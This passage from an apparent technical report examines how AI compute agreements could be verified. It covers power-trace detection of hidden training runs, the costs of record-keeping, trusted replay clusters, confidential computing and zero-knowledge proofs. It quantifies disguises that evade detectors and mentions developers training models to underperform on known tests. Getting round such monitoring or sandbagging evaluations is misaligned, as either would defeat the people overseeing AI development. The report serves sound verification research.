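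In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of runs whose frequency drifted by about 0.4 cycles a second. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When readings were averaged over a full second, which evens out a one-second cycle, detection fell to 32%.

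A 1% false-alarm rate per window means about three false alarms a day, so Kimpson and colleagues combine evidence across windows. For each window, they estimate the probability *p* that a facility without the large training run would score at least as high, and convert it to *e* = 1/(2√*p*). They multiply these values and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so five in a row are enough to raise an alarm, while a window with *p* = 0.5 reduces it by 29%. If the windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without the large run, the test raised three false alarms.

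The most effective disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87% of the runs that used it within a day. In small training experiments, that disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93%.

All the facility readings came from a model of data-centre power. Its training part draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real traces. The method looks for a regular cycle in power use, so it could mistake other cycles for training. On a real A100, the chip's own power control produced a rhythm within the range the program searches, and large batches of inference might do the same. A verifier would therefore need a list of each facility's harmless rhythms. The method also does not cover training in which the chips do not work in step.

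### Why power does not limit the amount of work

Energy might also seem a good basis for compute accounting, since every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the power of a chip as

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀,

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation, and *P*₀ is the power for everything else, such as cooling and leakage. The meter gives only *P*. A small number of expensive operations can therefore produce the same reading as a large number of cheap ones.

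The measured energy use of an NVIDIA A100 ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the number format. For 16-bit arithmetic alone, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. If an A100 spends 200 watts on computation for an hour, it uses 720,000 joules, which is enough for 3.3 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations at 2.19 picojoules each or 6.5 × 10¹⁷ at 1.10. The chip could have been working at anywhere from 29% to 58% of its capacity.

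Kimpson and colleagues demonstrated hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity that a power meter could not distinguish from honest work. Their calculated upper limit is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because they measure capacity in 16-bit operations, and an A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast. The true maximum lies somewhere between the two figures. The limit falls only if the verifier knows or assumes more:

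| What the verifier knows or assumes, each row adding to the one before | Upper limit on hidden work |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| Its energy cost, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as a typical piece of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

The first row already requires some way of confirming that the declared work ran, such as replay. The second requires the verifier to know the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for this is ready for use. Unless the verifier knows it, the limit stays at about 1. Even 0.059 is a lot in a large data centre. Their calculation covers only one chip, but if the same share applied to 100,000 H100s, it would equal the full capacity of 5,900 chips. Shavit's example of a forbidden run needed only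 314 chips for a year.

### Reading old records again

A verifier that keeps its telemetry can reanalyze it later with a better classifier. The first classifier that Rahman and Tajdari trained detected 6% of the runs in one family of disguises and none in another. After they retrained it with examples of both, it detected all of them. Even when they trained it only on other disguises, it detected 94% and 80%. A verifier that had kept the original readings could therefore have found most of the runs it had missed. To keep a run hidden, a prover also has to evade any classifier developed while the records are kept.

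This works only if the verifier keeps the raw readings. The last version of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used the change in memory use over the first 30 seconds, which earlier versions did not calculate. A verifier that had stored only the earlier features or verdicts could not have run the new version on past workloads. Kimpson could do his second analysis because Gargiulo and Kulp had published their traces in full.

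Later classifiers cannot recover details that the instrument never recorded. For example, one reading a second is too slow to follow a training cycle that lasts a second. The verifier has to choose the sampling rate before anyone knows what future classifiers will need, which is a reason to sample somewhat more often than current ones require. If the prover stores the readings, it should commit to them when they are recorded.

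Each new analysis of the archive can also produce new false alarms. One chip produces about a million 30-second windows a year, and a classifier with a 3.06% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 32,000 of them. A better classifier may also clear some windows flagged earlier, but inspectors could not investigate tens of thousands of windows from every chip. They could use the flags to decide which weight snapshots and training transcripts to request, if the prover had to keep those from the same period.

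## What records cost to make, store and check

Some records are cheap enough to keep for decades, while others would strain a data centre's budget within a year. This section compares their costs for a cluster of 100,000 H100-class accelerators running for a year. Baker and colleagues use a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100 in one estimate. At that price, the cluster costs about $1.75 billion a year, so every 1% of added cost or lost chip time comes to $17.5 million.

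Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if a regulation required it, and 20% if leaders strongly supported the scheme. For this cluster, 5% is about $88 million and 20% is $350 million. Shavit warns against going to the upper end of this range in agreements between states, because the history of arms control suggests that very strict verification can make states less likely to comply.

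### A year of records from one cluster

The log rate in the table below comes from Petrie and Aarne, and the totals for packaged traffic and its hashes come from Cankaya and colleagues. The other volumes are calculated from settings described earlier, assuming four bytes per counter reading, two per power reading, three per token and 5 TB per checkpoint. The last column uses a hard drive price of $1,216 per 30 TB, from August 2026.

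| Record | One year | Basis | Drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine chip counters, read once a second | 0.11 PB | Arithmetic | $5,000 |
| Operation logs, 10 KB a second per chip | 32 PB | Arithmetic from a published rate | $1.3 million |
| One training checkpoint an hour | 44 PB | Arithmetic | $1.8 million |
| Power traces, 39,000 readings a second per chip | 246 PB | Arithmetic | $10 million |
| Full memory snapshots, 0.1 a day per chip | 292 PB | Arithmetic | $12 million |
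| Outgoing answers with all their packaging | 1,260 PB | Published upper bound | $51 million |
| One hash for every outgoing token | 200 PB | Published upper bound | $8 million |
| Outgoing answers, tokens only | 19 PB | Arithmetic | $0.8 million |
| One hash for every 150 tokens | 1.3 PB | Arithmetic | $55,000 |

The snapshot figure is probably too high, because it assumes that the firmware copies all 80 GB of a chip's memory, while Shavit wants to copy only the weights. If the weights filled a tenth of the memory, a year of snapshots would take 29 PB. In either case, the verifier needs only 117 MB to store 3.65 million hashes of 32 bytes each.

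The figure for operation logs may be far too low. Petrie and Aarne assume that a chip runs ten kernels a second and that each takes 1 KB to describe. But an H100 at full speed could finish over 7,000 multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices a second. If each multiplication had its own entry, the logs would grow to about 22,000 PB a year. Training repeats nearly the same sequence of operations at every step, so software could store the sequence once and then log only the differences. Nobody has published a measurement of the size of such a log.

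### Why the traffic bound is so high

Cankaya and colleagues wanted to show that storage would be affordable even with very wasteful data management. They assume that all 100,000 chips answer users at full capacity all year. They also assume that each token is sent in its own message, with about 200 bytes of packaging, and that each message gets its own network frame and hash.

A sensible design would avoid most of this. The packaging is largely predictable, so the prover could store only the tokens and rebuild the rest when the verifier asks for it. Sending ten tokens in each message would remove about 90% of the packaging, and Cankaya and colleagues also recommend this to stop the verifier from guessing short texts from their hashes. Compression would reduce storage further, and they expect all these changes together to reduce it by several orders of magnitude.

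Their calculation leaves out prompts, which they consider negligible. Leaving them out is reasonable when each token carries 200 bytes of packaging, but not once the packaging is removed. In their pessimistic case, users send 20 times as many tokens as they receive, so at three bytes per token the prompts would take about 380 PB a year. Much of this may be repeated text, since programs often resend a whole conversation with each new message, and the prover could store that text once. A text service would therefore need between about 20 and 400 PB a year. The activation fingerprints that Karvonen and colleagues tested would add 2 to 46 PB, depending on whether both sides use the same type of GPU.

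### Drive prices in late 2026

The paper's estimate of €22.5 million for drives assumes an early 2026 price of €500 for 28 TB. Prices have since risen sharply, largely because AI data centres are buying so much storage (Shanklin, *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, September 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*, the price of a 30 TB hard drive rose from $495 in the third quarter of 2025 to $1,216 in August 2026. These figures come from VDURA, which sells storage systems. Buyers without long-term contracts were paying 30% to 40% more than the August price, which would raise the cost of drives for the full traffic bound to $66–72 million.

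Later reports show storage prices rising. Kovar (2026), in *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent*, reported increases of up to 40% on NetApp's hard-drive systems from 31 October. One shop's price for the same 20 TB drive rose from $249.99 in November 2024 to $549.99 two years later, according to Kretzschmar (2026), in *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*.

Solid-state drives would be a poor choice for archives because, at $22,600 for 30 TB, storing the full traffic bound on them would cost about $950 million. Baker and colleagues estimated that storing users' data for a month would add on the order of 0.01% to the cost of processing it, assuming solid-state drives at $45 a terabyte. The estimate still holds for hard drives, which now cost about $41 a terabyte. With enterprise solid-state drives, the added cost would be about 17 times higher, though still below 1%.

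VDURA prices a 25 PB storage system at $12.86 million, and by its own index the drives account for about 40% of that. Supply may also be a problem, since the two largest manufacturers have told investors that their data-centre hard drives are sold out through 2027. One of them, Seagate, shipped 695,000 PB of these drives in its 2026 financial year, according to Asianet Newsable's *WDC, STX Stocks Slide Up To 10%*. If all 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count produced packaged traffic at the upper bound, a year of that traffic would fill more than a third of the capacity Seagate shipped, while the answer tokens alone would fill about half a percent.

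### Lost chip time, replay and auditors

Pausing chips to take snapshots can cost far more than the drives that store them. Copying 80 GB to the host computer takes at least 0.6 seconds at the H100's PCIe speed of 128 GB/s. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, the cluster takes 10,000 snapshots a day. If all 100,000 chips worked on one training run and stopped for every snapshot, they would lose about 6,250 seconds a day, or 7.2% of their time. That is more than the 5% that Petrie and Aarne think a regulation could impose. The lost time is worth $127 million a year, over ten times the price of the drives.

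The loss is much smaller in smaller runs, because each freeze pauses fewer chips. A run on 16,000 chips would lose about 1.2% of its time. If the weights fill a tenth of the memory, copying only them would reduce the full cluster's loss to 0.7%. To limit these losses, Shavit recommends taking snapshots only as often as detection requires.

Recording and repeatable arithmetic also slow the work. Jin and colleagues measured slowdowns of at least 11% on their largest model. An 11% slowdown would cost this cluster $193 million a year, though larger models may slow down less. How much deterministic kernels slow the work depends on the hardware. Baker and colleagues note that Google trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, using its own TPUs. They also quote an engineer who explains that GPUs perform better when the order of operations can vary.

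Checking a sample of a deployed model's answers takes one accelerator only minutes, but replaying 1% of the cluster's training would cost $17.5 million in chip time. Shavit therefore hopes for cheaper, less precise tests that trigger a full replay only when something looks wrong.

Replay also requires suitable chips. Renting 128 H100s for a trusted cluster would cost $2.2 million a year, and three sets for three parties would cost $6.7 million, not including physical security. Chips drop out of frontier use within a few years. To replay five-year-old work exactly, a verifier might have to keep spare parts and maintain machines that nobody else still uses, or rely on software that imitates those machines. Shavit expects that keeping compatible clusters could be quite challenging.

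Skilled labour is the hardest cost to estimate. Petrie and Aarne warn that engineers could need a lot of time to check that a workload was not subtly designed to hide a violation, especially if each developer uses a different architecture. If 500 jobs each took an engineer a week, the audit would need about ten person-years, or $3 million at an assumed $300,000 a year. Physical inspection of the chips would add to this cost. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running inside the prover's secure hardware could review the logs, which might reduce the engineers' work.

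### Fewer snapshots or shorter retention

A prover that wants to store half as much snapshot data can either take half as many snapshots or delete them after half the time. Suppose it secretly carries out Shavit's example run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 60 days. This occupies 1,910 of the cluster's 100,000 chips. Inspectors come once a year and draw 120 chips at random, and any snapshot from the run counts as evidence. The chance of detection is

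1 − [1 − 0.0191 × (1 − exp(−*fd*))]¹²⁰,

where *f* is the average number of snapshots per chip per day and *d* is the number of days of the run still covered by the records. With *f* = 0.1 and all 60 days on record, a chip from the run has a 99.8% chance of holding at least one snapshot, and the inspectors have a 90% chance of finding the run.

| | Every 10 days, kept a year | Every 20 days, kept a year | Every 10 days, kept six months |
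|---|---|---|---|
| Full-memory snapshots in storage | 292 PB | 146 PB | 146 PB |
| Run ended one month before the inspection | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| Run ended eight months before | 90% | 89% | 0% |
| Run ended at a random time in the past year | 89% | 87% | 44% |

Taking half as many snapshots hardly affects detection, because a chip that works on the run for 60 days still takes three on average. It also halves the time that chips spend waiting, which could save up to $63 million a year in a cluster-wide run, as well as $6 million in drives. Halving the retention period saves money only on drives and halves the chance of detection. A prover that knew the inspection dates could evade detection more often than in the random case by starting its run just after an inspection, so that every snapshot would be deleted before the next inspection.

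Snapshots can become too rare. With one every hundred days, most chips in the run would take none, and the chance of detection would fall to 65% even with complete records.

More frequent inspections can make up for short retention. If the prover keeps snapshots for six months and inspectors draw 120 chips every six months, the chance of detection returns to about 90%, but inspectors examine twice as many chips. Drawing 60 chips each time would give only about 68%. Records should therefore last at least as long as the longest gap between inspections, with extra time for the length of a run and audit delays.

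How long to keep a record depends on its type. Counters and hashes are so small that a verifier could keep them indefinitely, and old counter readings become more useful as classifiers improve. But a hash is of little use once the prover has deleted the data it was computed from, unless exact replay can reproduce that data. The training transcript has to be kept as long as the snapshots it explains.

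Baker and colleagues suggest keeping users' prompts and answers for only a short period, perhaps days, if checks find no discrepancies. A week of answer tokens would fit on 13 of the 30 TB drives. The verifier would have to choose its samples within that week, and the prover could then delete everything else. Deletion also limits how much private data is exposed, but the verifier could not return to the unsampled answers if it became suspicious a year later.

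### What financial markets keep

Financial regulators already require detailed, timestamped records from an entire industry. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a central database of orders and trades in US stock and options markets. Cankaya and colleagues cite the CAT and the EU's MiFID II rules for financial markets as evidence that network taps can produce records for regulators. Commercial FPGA-based taps handle 10 to 400 gigabits a second, and regulators use them to monitor traders who have a motive to hide what they did.

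Under changes approved in March 2026, the CAT's operators may delete most data after three years, market makers' options quotes after six months, and temporary processing data after 15 days, according to Mondaq's *The CAT's New Diet*. These deletions should save $23.5–32 million a year from a budget of about $188 million, more than any other change in the package. The next largest saving, $12.5–17 million, comes from no longer reprocessing data that firms submit late. Linking and correcting entries could also add a lot to the cost of storing AI records.

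The SEC (2026), the US securities regulator, said the March package followed a decade of rising costs and would save a total of $50–70 million a year. By November, the SEC (2026) reported that this and other changes had cut projected annual operating costs by more than $100 million. It had also stopped collecting personally identifiable information.

The CAT is good evidence that a government can make companies keep timestamped records for years. It is weaker evidence that a treaty could do the same, because the SEC has legal power over the firms and can read their data directly. A verifier of AI workloads may have neither advantage, and would also have to rerun some of the computations.

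### Who would pay

Shavit separates the prover's cost of complying from the verifier's cost of enforcing, and notes that governments could make provers pay for compliance. A data-centre operator would then pay for drives, slower chips and its own staff, while the verifier would pay for inspectors and audits. The operator and verifier would have to agree on a budget for the trusted cluster, since it serves both. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could store their own prompts and answers, which would shift some of the cost to them.

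Exchanges and securities associations currently have to maintain the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), but the SEC proposed in November 2026 to take direct control of it and pay its own costs with money appropriated by Congress. The SEC cited persistent concerns about cost overruns, funding and governance. Firms would still have to record and report the data.

If provers pay for storage and verifiers pay for inspections, the two sides will want different retention periods, because a shorter period saves the prover money on drives but makes the verifier pay for more inspections. If an agreement fixes the retention period but not the number of inspections, a shortage of inspectors could weaken the check without anyone breaking the rules.

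## What records reveal, and who may read them

A record detailed enough to satisfy an inspector may also contain the weights of a model that took months to train, or a user's question to a chatbot about an illness. The prover therefore objects to inspection partly because of money and partly because of who will see this information.

### Three interests in one archive

Developers want to protect their weights, training data and methods, though these secrets lose value as newer models appear. Users want privacy for their prompts and answers, which may stay sensitive for life, and nobody in the negotiations is required to represent them. A state worries about revealing what its own agencies do with AI and how much spare computing power it has. It also worries that the inspection equipment could give a foreign intelligence service access to its systems. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which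 the verifier is a government working with all its domestic companies to steal the prover's weights, code and data.

| Record | What a reader could learn | Whose interest is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Pieces of the model, and with enough of them the whole | Developer |
| Training transcript | Full weights, settings, and the data in order | Developer, and people who appear in the data |
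| Operation log | The model's structure and how the company divides work among chips | Developer |
| Prompts and answers | What customers asked, including documents they pasted in | Users, and the state if its agencies are customers |
| Hashes of network traffic | How much data the building sends, and when | Developer and state |
| Counters and power traces | When chips train, answer users or stand idle, and a hint of the model's size | State |

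The table includes hashes because even a list of them reveals information. A verifier that counts the hashes arriving each second can estimate how many tokens the data centre is producing, which competitors and investors would pay to know.

### Guessing what a hash covers

Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data, but a verifier can hash every plausible text and look for a match. A language model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens. If the gateway hashed each token separately, in a predictable format, the verifier could compute 200,000 hashes once and use them to read every answer.

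Cankaya and colleagues estimate how long a text has to be to withstand this. A chip built for mining Bitcoin computes about 200 trillion hashes a second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month. If each token could be any of the 200,000, the number of tokens that the chip could guess in a month would be

log(5.2 × 10²⁰) / log(200,000) ≈ 3.9.

Ordinary text is more predictable. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, the same calculation gives 6.9 tokens, so the verifier could guess a text of fewer than about seven tokens within a month. Using a thousand such chips would add only one token. The estimate overstates what the verifier could do, because a chip that could hash these longer messages would probably be 10 to 100 times slower.

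Hashing longer pieces would make the text harder to recover by guessing. If every message held ten tokens, one chip would need about 160 million years to try all the plausible texts, and users would hardly notice that text arrives ten tokens at a time. Alternatively, one hash could cover about 100 frames. Messages today also contain details, such as timestamps, that a verifier may not know, but future standard templates might omit them.

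A text's length does not protect it if the verifier already has a copy. The verifier can hash a document it suspects the chips processed, or a thirty-word refusal that a model may repeat every time, and look for a match, provided it can reproduce the rest of the hashed piece. It could also hash every openly published model and recognise one on a company's chips. This is useful for finding a forbidden model but unwelcome to a company that has not told its customers whose model it uses. Hashes of individual training texts, as in the scheme by Choi and colleagues, would let the verifier test whether a certain book or web page was in the training data.

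Cryptographers usually prevent such comparisons by adding a secret random number to each item before hashing it. The prover stores the number and reveals it only when it has to open the record. This also stops the verifier from recognising known models by their hashes alone, so the two sides would have to decide which records to protect this way.

### A sealed cluster that gives only a verdict

A hash proves nothing about compliance until somebody, or something, examines the data behind it. Shavit's solution is the trusted cluster, and his procedure for checking a training run goes as follows:

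1. The prover reports the hashes that its chips logged, together with hashes of the settings, each checkpoint and each piece of training data. It may also have to report how far the weights moved between checkpoints, to help the verifier decide where to look.
2. The verifier picks the segments it wants to check and a random sample of the training data. So far it has only hashes.
3. The verifier gives the chosen hashes to the cluster, and the prover gives the cluster the data.
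4. The cluster checks the data against the hashes and replays the segments.
5. It reports "passed" or "failed". A failure leads to an investigation.
6. If the prover passed, the cluster runs further programs that test whether the training obeyed the rules, for example by measuring the finished model's score on an agreed test.

The verifier has to trust that the cluster calculates correctly, and the prover has to trust that the cluster cannot communicate with the outside world and keeps nothing after the check. A third party could run the cluster, or the prover and verifier could oversee it together. Shavit cites as a precedent the secure centres where the US Census Bureau lets researchers work with confidential records.

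He concludes that the prover discloses no sensitive information. The data themselves do stay secret, but the number of hashes would reveal roughly the size of the dataset and the length of the run, unless the prover pads the list. Each pass-or-fail verdict also reveals up to one bit, so 3,200 verdicts reveal at most 400 bytes, while a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB. The verifier could not steal a model this way, but one bit is enough to answer a question such as "Does the training data include this document?" Both sides therefore need to approve every program before the cluster runs it.

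Cankaya's version restricts the output further. The verifier's challenges enter through a one-way optical link. If the cluster finds nothing wrong, it releases only the hashes it has checked. If it finds a problem, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data. A dishonest device inside the cluster could still leak one bit with each deliberate fault, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a maximum number of faults.

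The cluster's cost depends on how much it has to replay and how many kinds of chip it has to support. Renting 128 H100s costs about $2.2 million a year, and Shavit suggests a separate cluster for each type of training chip, which would multiply that cost.

### Confidential computing

The two sides could rely on an enclave, or trusted execution environment, like the one in which AFTUNE reruns blocks of training, instead of guarding a special building. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which outside evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts they did not want Google to see. Google DeepMind (2026) says that previously either the evaluators had to hand over their prompts or the company had to hand over its weights.

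The enclave encrypts its memory with a key that it creates when it starts and destroys when it stops. It also hashes all the software it loads and signs the result with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Each side can build the same software from public source code, hash it and compare the result with the signed hash. Each side sends in its weights or prompts only after this check.

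Developers may also want to hide parts of the code that runs the model. Trask and colleagues let them do this, but the enclave allows hidden code to call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The evaluators can then be fairly confident that the hidden code will not copy their prompts.

This arrangement protects both sides as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not collude. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators' protection from Google depended on the chip makers and on software that Google could not secretly change. Companies may accept this dependence, but rival states would have the same reasons to distrust the maker of an enclave as the maker of an on-chip recorder.

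The pilot tested a model's behavior rather than checking records of past work, but the same kind of facility could do both. Cankaya and colleagues suggest replaying challenged computations in a facility designed by Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) describes how evaluators could study a model's internal calculations through a standard interface without receiving its weights, while a controlled exit limits what they can take away. It offers three ways to distribute trust between the parties and describes the underlying hardware as ready for production, although the interface still has to be built and tested.

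ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, is less confident about that foundation. It warns that confidential computing is very difficult to use securely, that highly sensitive data require attention to the whole supply chain, and that the available software is immature. Scher and Thiergart expected secure evaluations of this kind to take one to four years and thought that resisting serious attackers might require new chips. The two views are compatible if "ready" means ready for companies that can enforce a contract in court.

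Trask and colleagues, citing earlier work, put the computing overhead below 5%. Looking inside a model adds more overhead. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company, Tinfoil, sells such services, report tests that Pour Demain ran on Tinfoil's platform (*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, 2026). On GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, confidential computing added 6.7% to the time of ordinary inference and 33.4% when a tool was copying out the model's internal numbers.

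Those percentages compare the same program with and without encryption, so they leave out the larger slowdown, which comes from the tool itself. The tool prevents the software from replaying a prepared list of instructions, the method that normally makes token generation fast. In a second set of timings, ordinary inference took 0.445 seconds, the same work with the tool took 1.567 seconds, and adding confidential computing raised that to 2.168 seconds, nearly five times the ordinary time. A facility that checks only a small sample can tolerate this delay. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that switching off that method only for the layers under study would recover some of the speed.

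Petrie and colleagues point out another reason to hide the tests from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to behave well, or to do badly, on those exact tasks.

### A language model as the inspector

Replay can show that the declared model produced an answer, but a rule may also forbid certain uses, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Enforcing such a rule requires understanding what users were asking for. Cankaya considers forbidden use of a permitted model the hardest violation to detect, and proposes "inspector agents", AI systems that would read sampled records inside the sealed environment.

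No human would have to see the text unless an agent flagged it. But the verifier has to trust the agent to judge the records well and to resist anything in them that might mislead it, and the prover has to trust that the agent's reports contain nothing beyond the agreed verdict. Both sides would have to approve the same model and instructions. If each side used its own, the two agents would often disagree about borderline cases, and no verdict could leave the cluster.

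If the inspecting model is as large as the one it inspects, reading a sample takes about as little chip time as replaying it. At the same speed, reading every answer from a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would require another 25,000 accelerators. False alarms may be a bigger problem than the computing power needed. If an agent read a million conversations a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, people would have to decide what to do about 1,000 innocent users every day.

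### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Neither side would need a sealed cluster. Shavit judged in 2023 that such proofs were too inefficient for long training runs. Baker and colleagues later estimated that they would make training about 500,000 times as expensive, which would raise the cost of a $100 million run to $50 trillion.

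In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued that this estimate applies only to existing methods, which convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic and prove the entire calculation. Their design would instead prove samples of the rounded arithmetic that the chips actually performed.

Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, data and starting weights. During training, it publishes hashes of six blocks of intermediate results in every layer at every step, and network taps hash the messages between servers. When the auditor challenges a step, the developer reruns it on its own chips and feeds the resulting numbers to a program that produces a proof, which is all the auditor receives. The program first confirms that the numbers match the published hashes, then picks random entries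 and checks each one, for instance by multiplying a row of the input by a column of weights and comparing the result with the reported output.

For a model with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the developer's extra cost at $2–10 million:

| Part of the work | Added cost |
|---|---|
| Forcing the chips to give exactly repeatable results | 1.6–8.2% |
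| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps (81 TB) | less than 0.1% |

The comparison with Baker's estimate makes the new design look better than it should, because these figures exclude the overhead of producing the proofs. The first row comes from tests with a 7-billion-weight model and eight H100s. Large models are often split so that several chips share each layer, and the available settings for repeatable results can then reduce communication speed by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a custom kernel to avoid this slowdown.

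Even with the proofs, the auditor would need an independent record of the network traffic, because otherwise a developer could publish consistent hashes for a run that never happened. That record has to come from taps that belong to the auditor or, as a weaker substitute, from network cards that sign statements about their own software. Using taps means the developer has to accept the auditor's equipment in its data centre.

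Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and expect a working demonstration within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. The demonstration would not cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, which many leading developers now depend on. The paper's title claims that verification is possible, and the paper gives good reasons to think the old cost estimate is not a fixed limit, but nobody has yet verified a training run this way.

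### When the records may be opened

Any method of checking needs a rule about when to use it. With **routine audits**, the verifier draws samples on a regular schedule. The detection probabilities calculated for snapshots and replay all assume routine audits, because a snapshot can expose a violator only if the verifier examines it. The drawback is that machines regularly process the data of innocent developers and users.

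**Sealed records**, opened only after an incident, expose much less. The parties could encrypt them and divide the key using a method Adi Shamir published in 1979, so that any two of three holders can open the archive. The prover could not then block access alone, and it would not have to fear that the verifier would secretly read everything. But a hidden training run might not cause a visible incident, and the parties may disagree about what counts as one. They would also have to keep the records for as long as an incident might take to be discovered.

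**Release after a delay** works well for protecting trade secrets, because a model's details matter less once its developer has replaced it with newer ones. It does little to protect users, because information such as their medical questions can remain sensitive for years. The verifier also learns of violations too late to stop them, though the prospect of later exposure may still deter some provers.

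An agreement can apply different rules to different records. Routine audits of counters and weight snapshots would expose few users, while prompts and answers could stay sealed unless an audit failed. For disputed results, Cankaya proposes giving investigators a little more information at each stage. He cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating a dispute on ambiguous technical evidence.

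### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

In their copyright suit against OpenAI, the New York Times and other publishers argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

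OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The company said the order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business customers who used its models through their own software. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers whose contracts said OpenAI would store nothing. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users for the sake of speculative evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June, and the court also refused to let individual users join the case to defend their privacy.

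The parties later agreed that the general duty to preserve new logs would end on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

A court with power over a company might likewise order it to hand over an archive of prompts kept for checking AI agreements, even in an unrelated dispute and whatever the agreement says about access. Sealing rules would therefore need the force of law in every country where the records are kept. Deleting data early is more reliable, because the company cannot hand over data it no longer has.

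### Storage limits in European law

In contrast to Wang's order, Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets an organisation keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. An archive could still be kept for verification, but somebody would have to state its purpose and justify the retention period. A legal duty to keep data can override a user's request for deletion, but only if the duty comes from EU or national law. The record-keeping rules in an AI treaty would therefore probably need European legislation to take effect. Article 48 also limits the enforcement of foreign orders to hand over personal data, unless an international agreement supports them.

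Removing names, as the court required for the 20 million conversations, is less useful here. An edited conversation no longer matches its hash, and the model may respond differently to an edited prompt. The prover could make edited copies for other purposes, but the trusted cluster needs the original.

The short retention period that Baker and colleagues suggest for prompts and answers fits the European rule best. With 3,200 checks a week, the cluster would examine about one answer token in 250 million, along with the prompts and earlier text needed to replay it.
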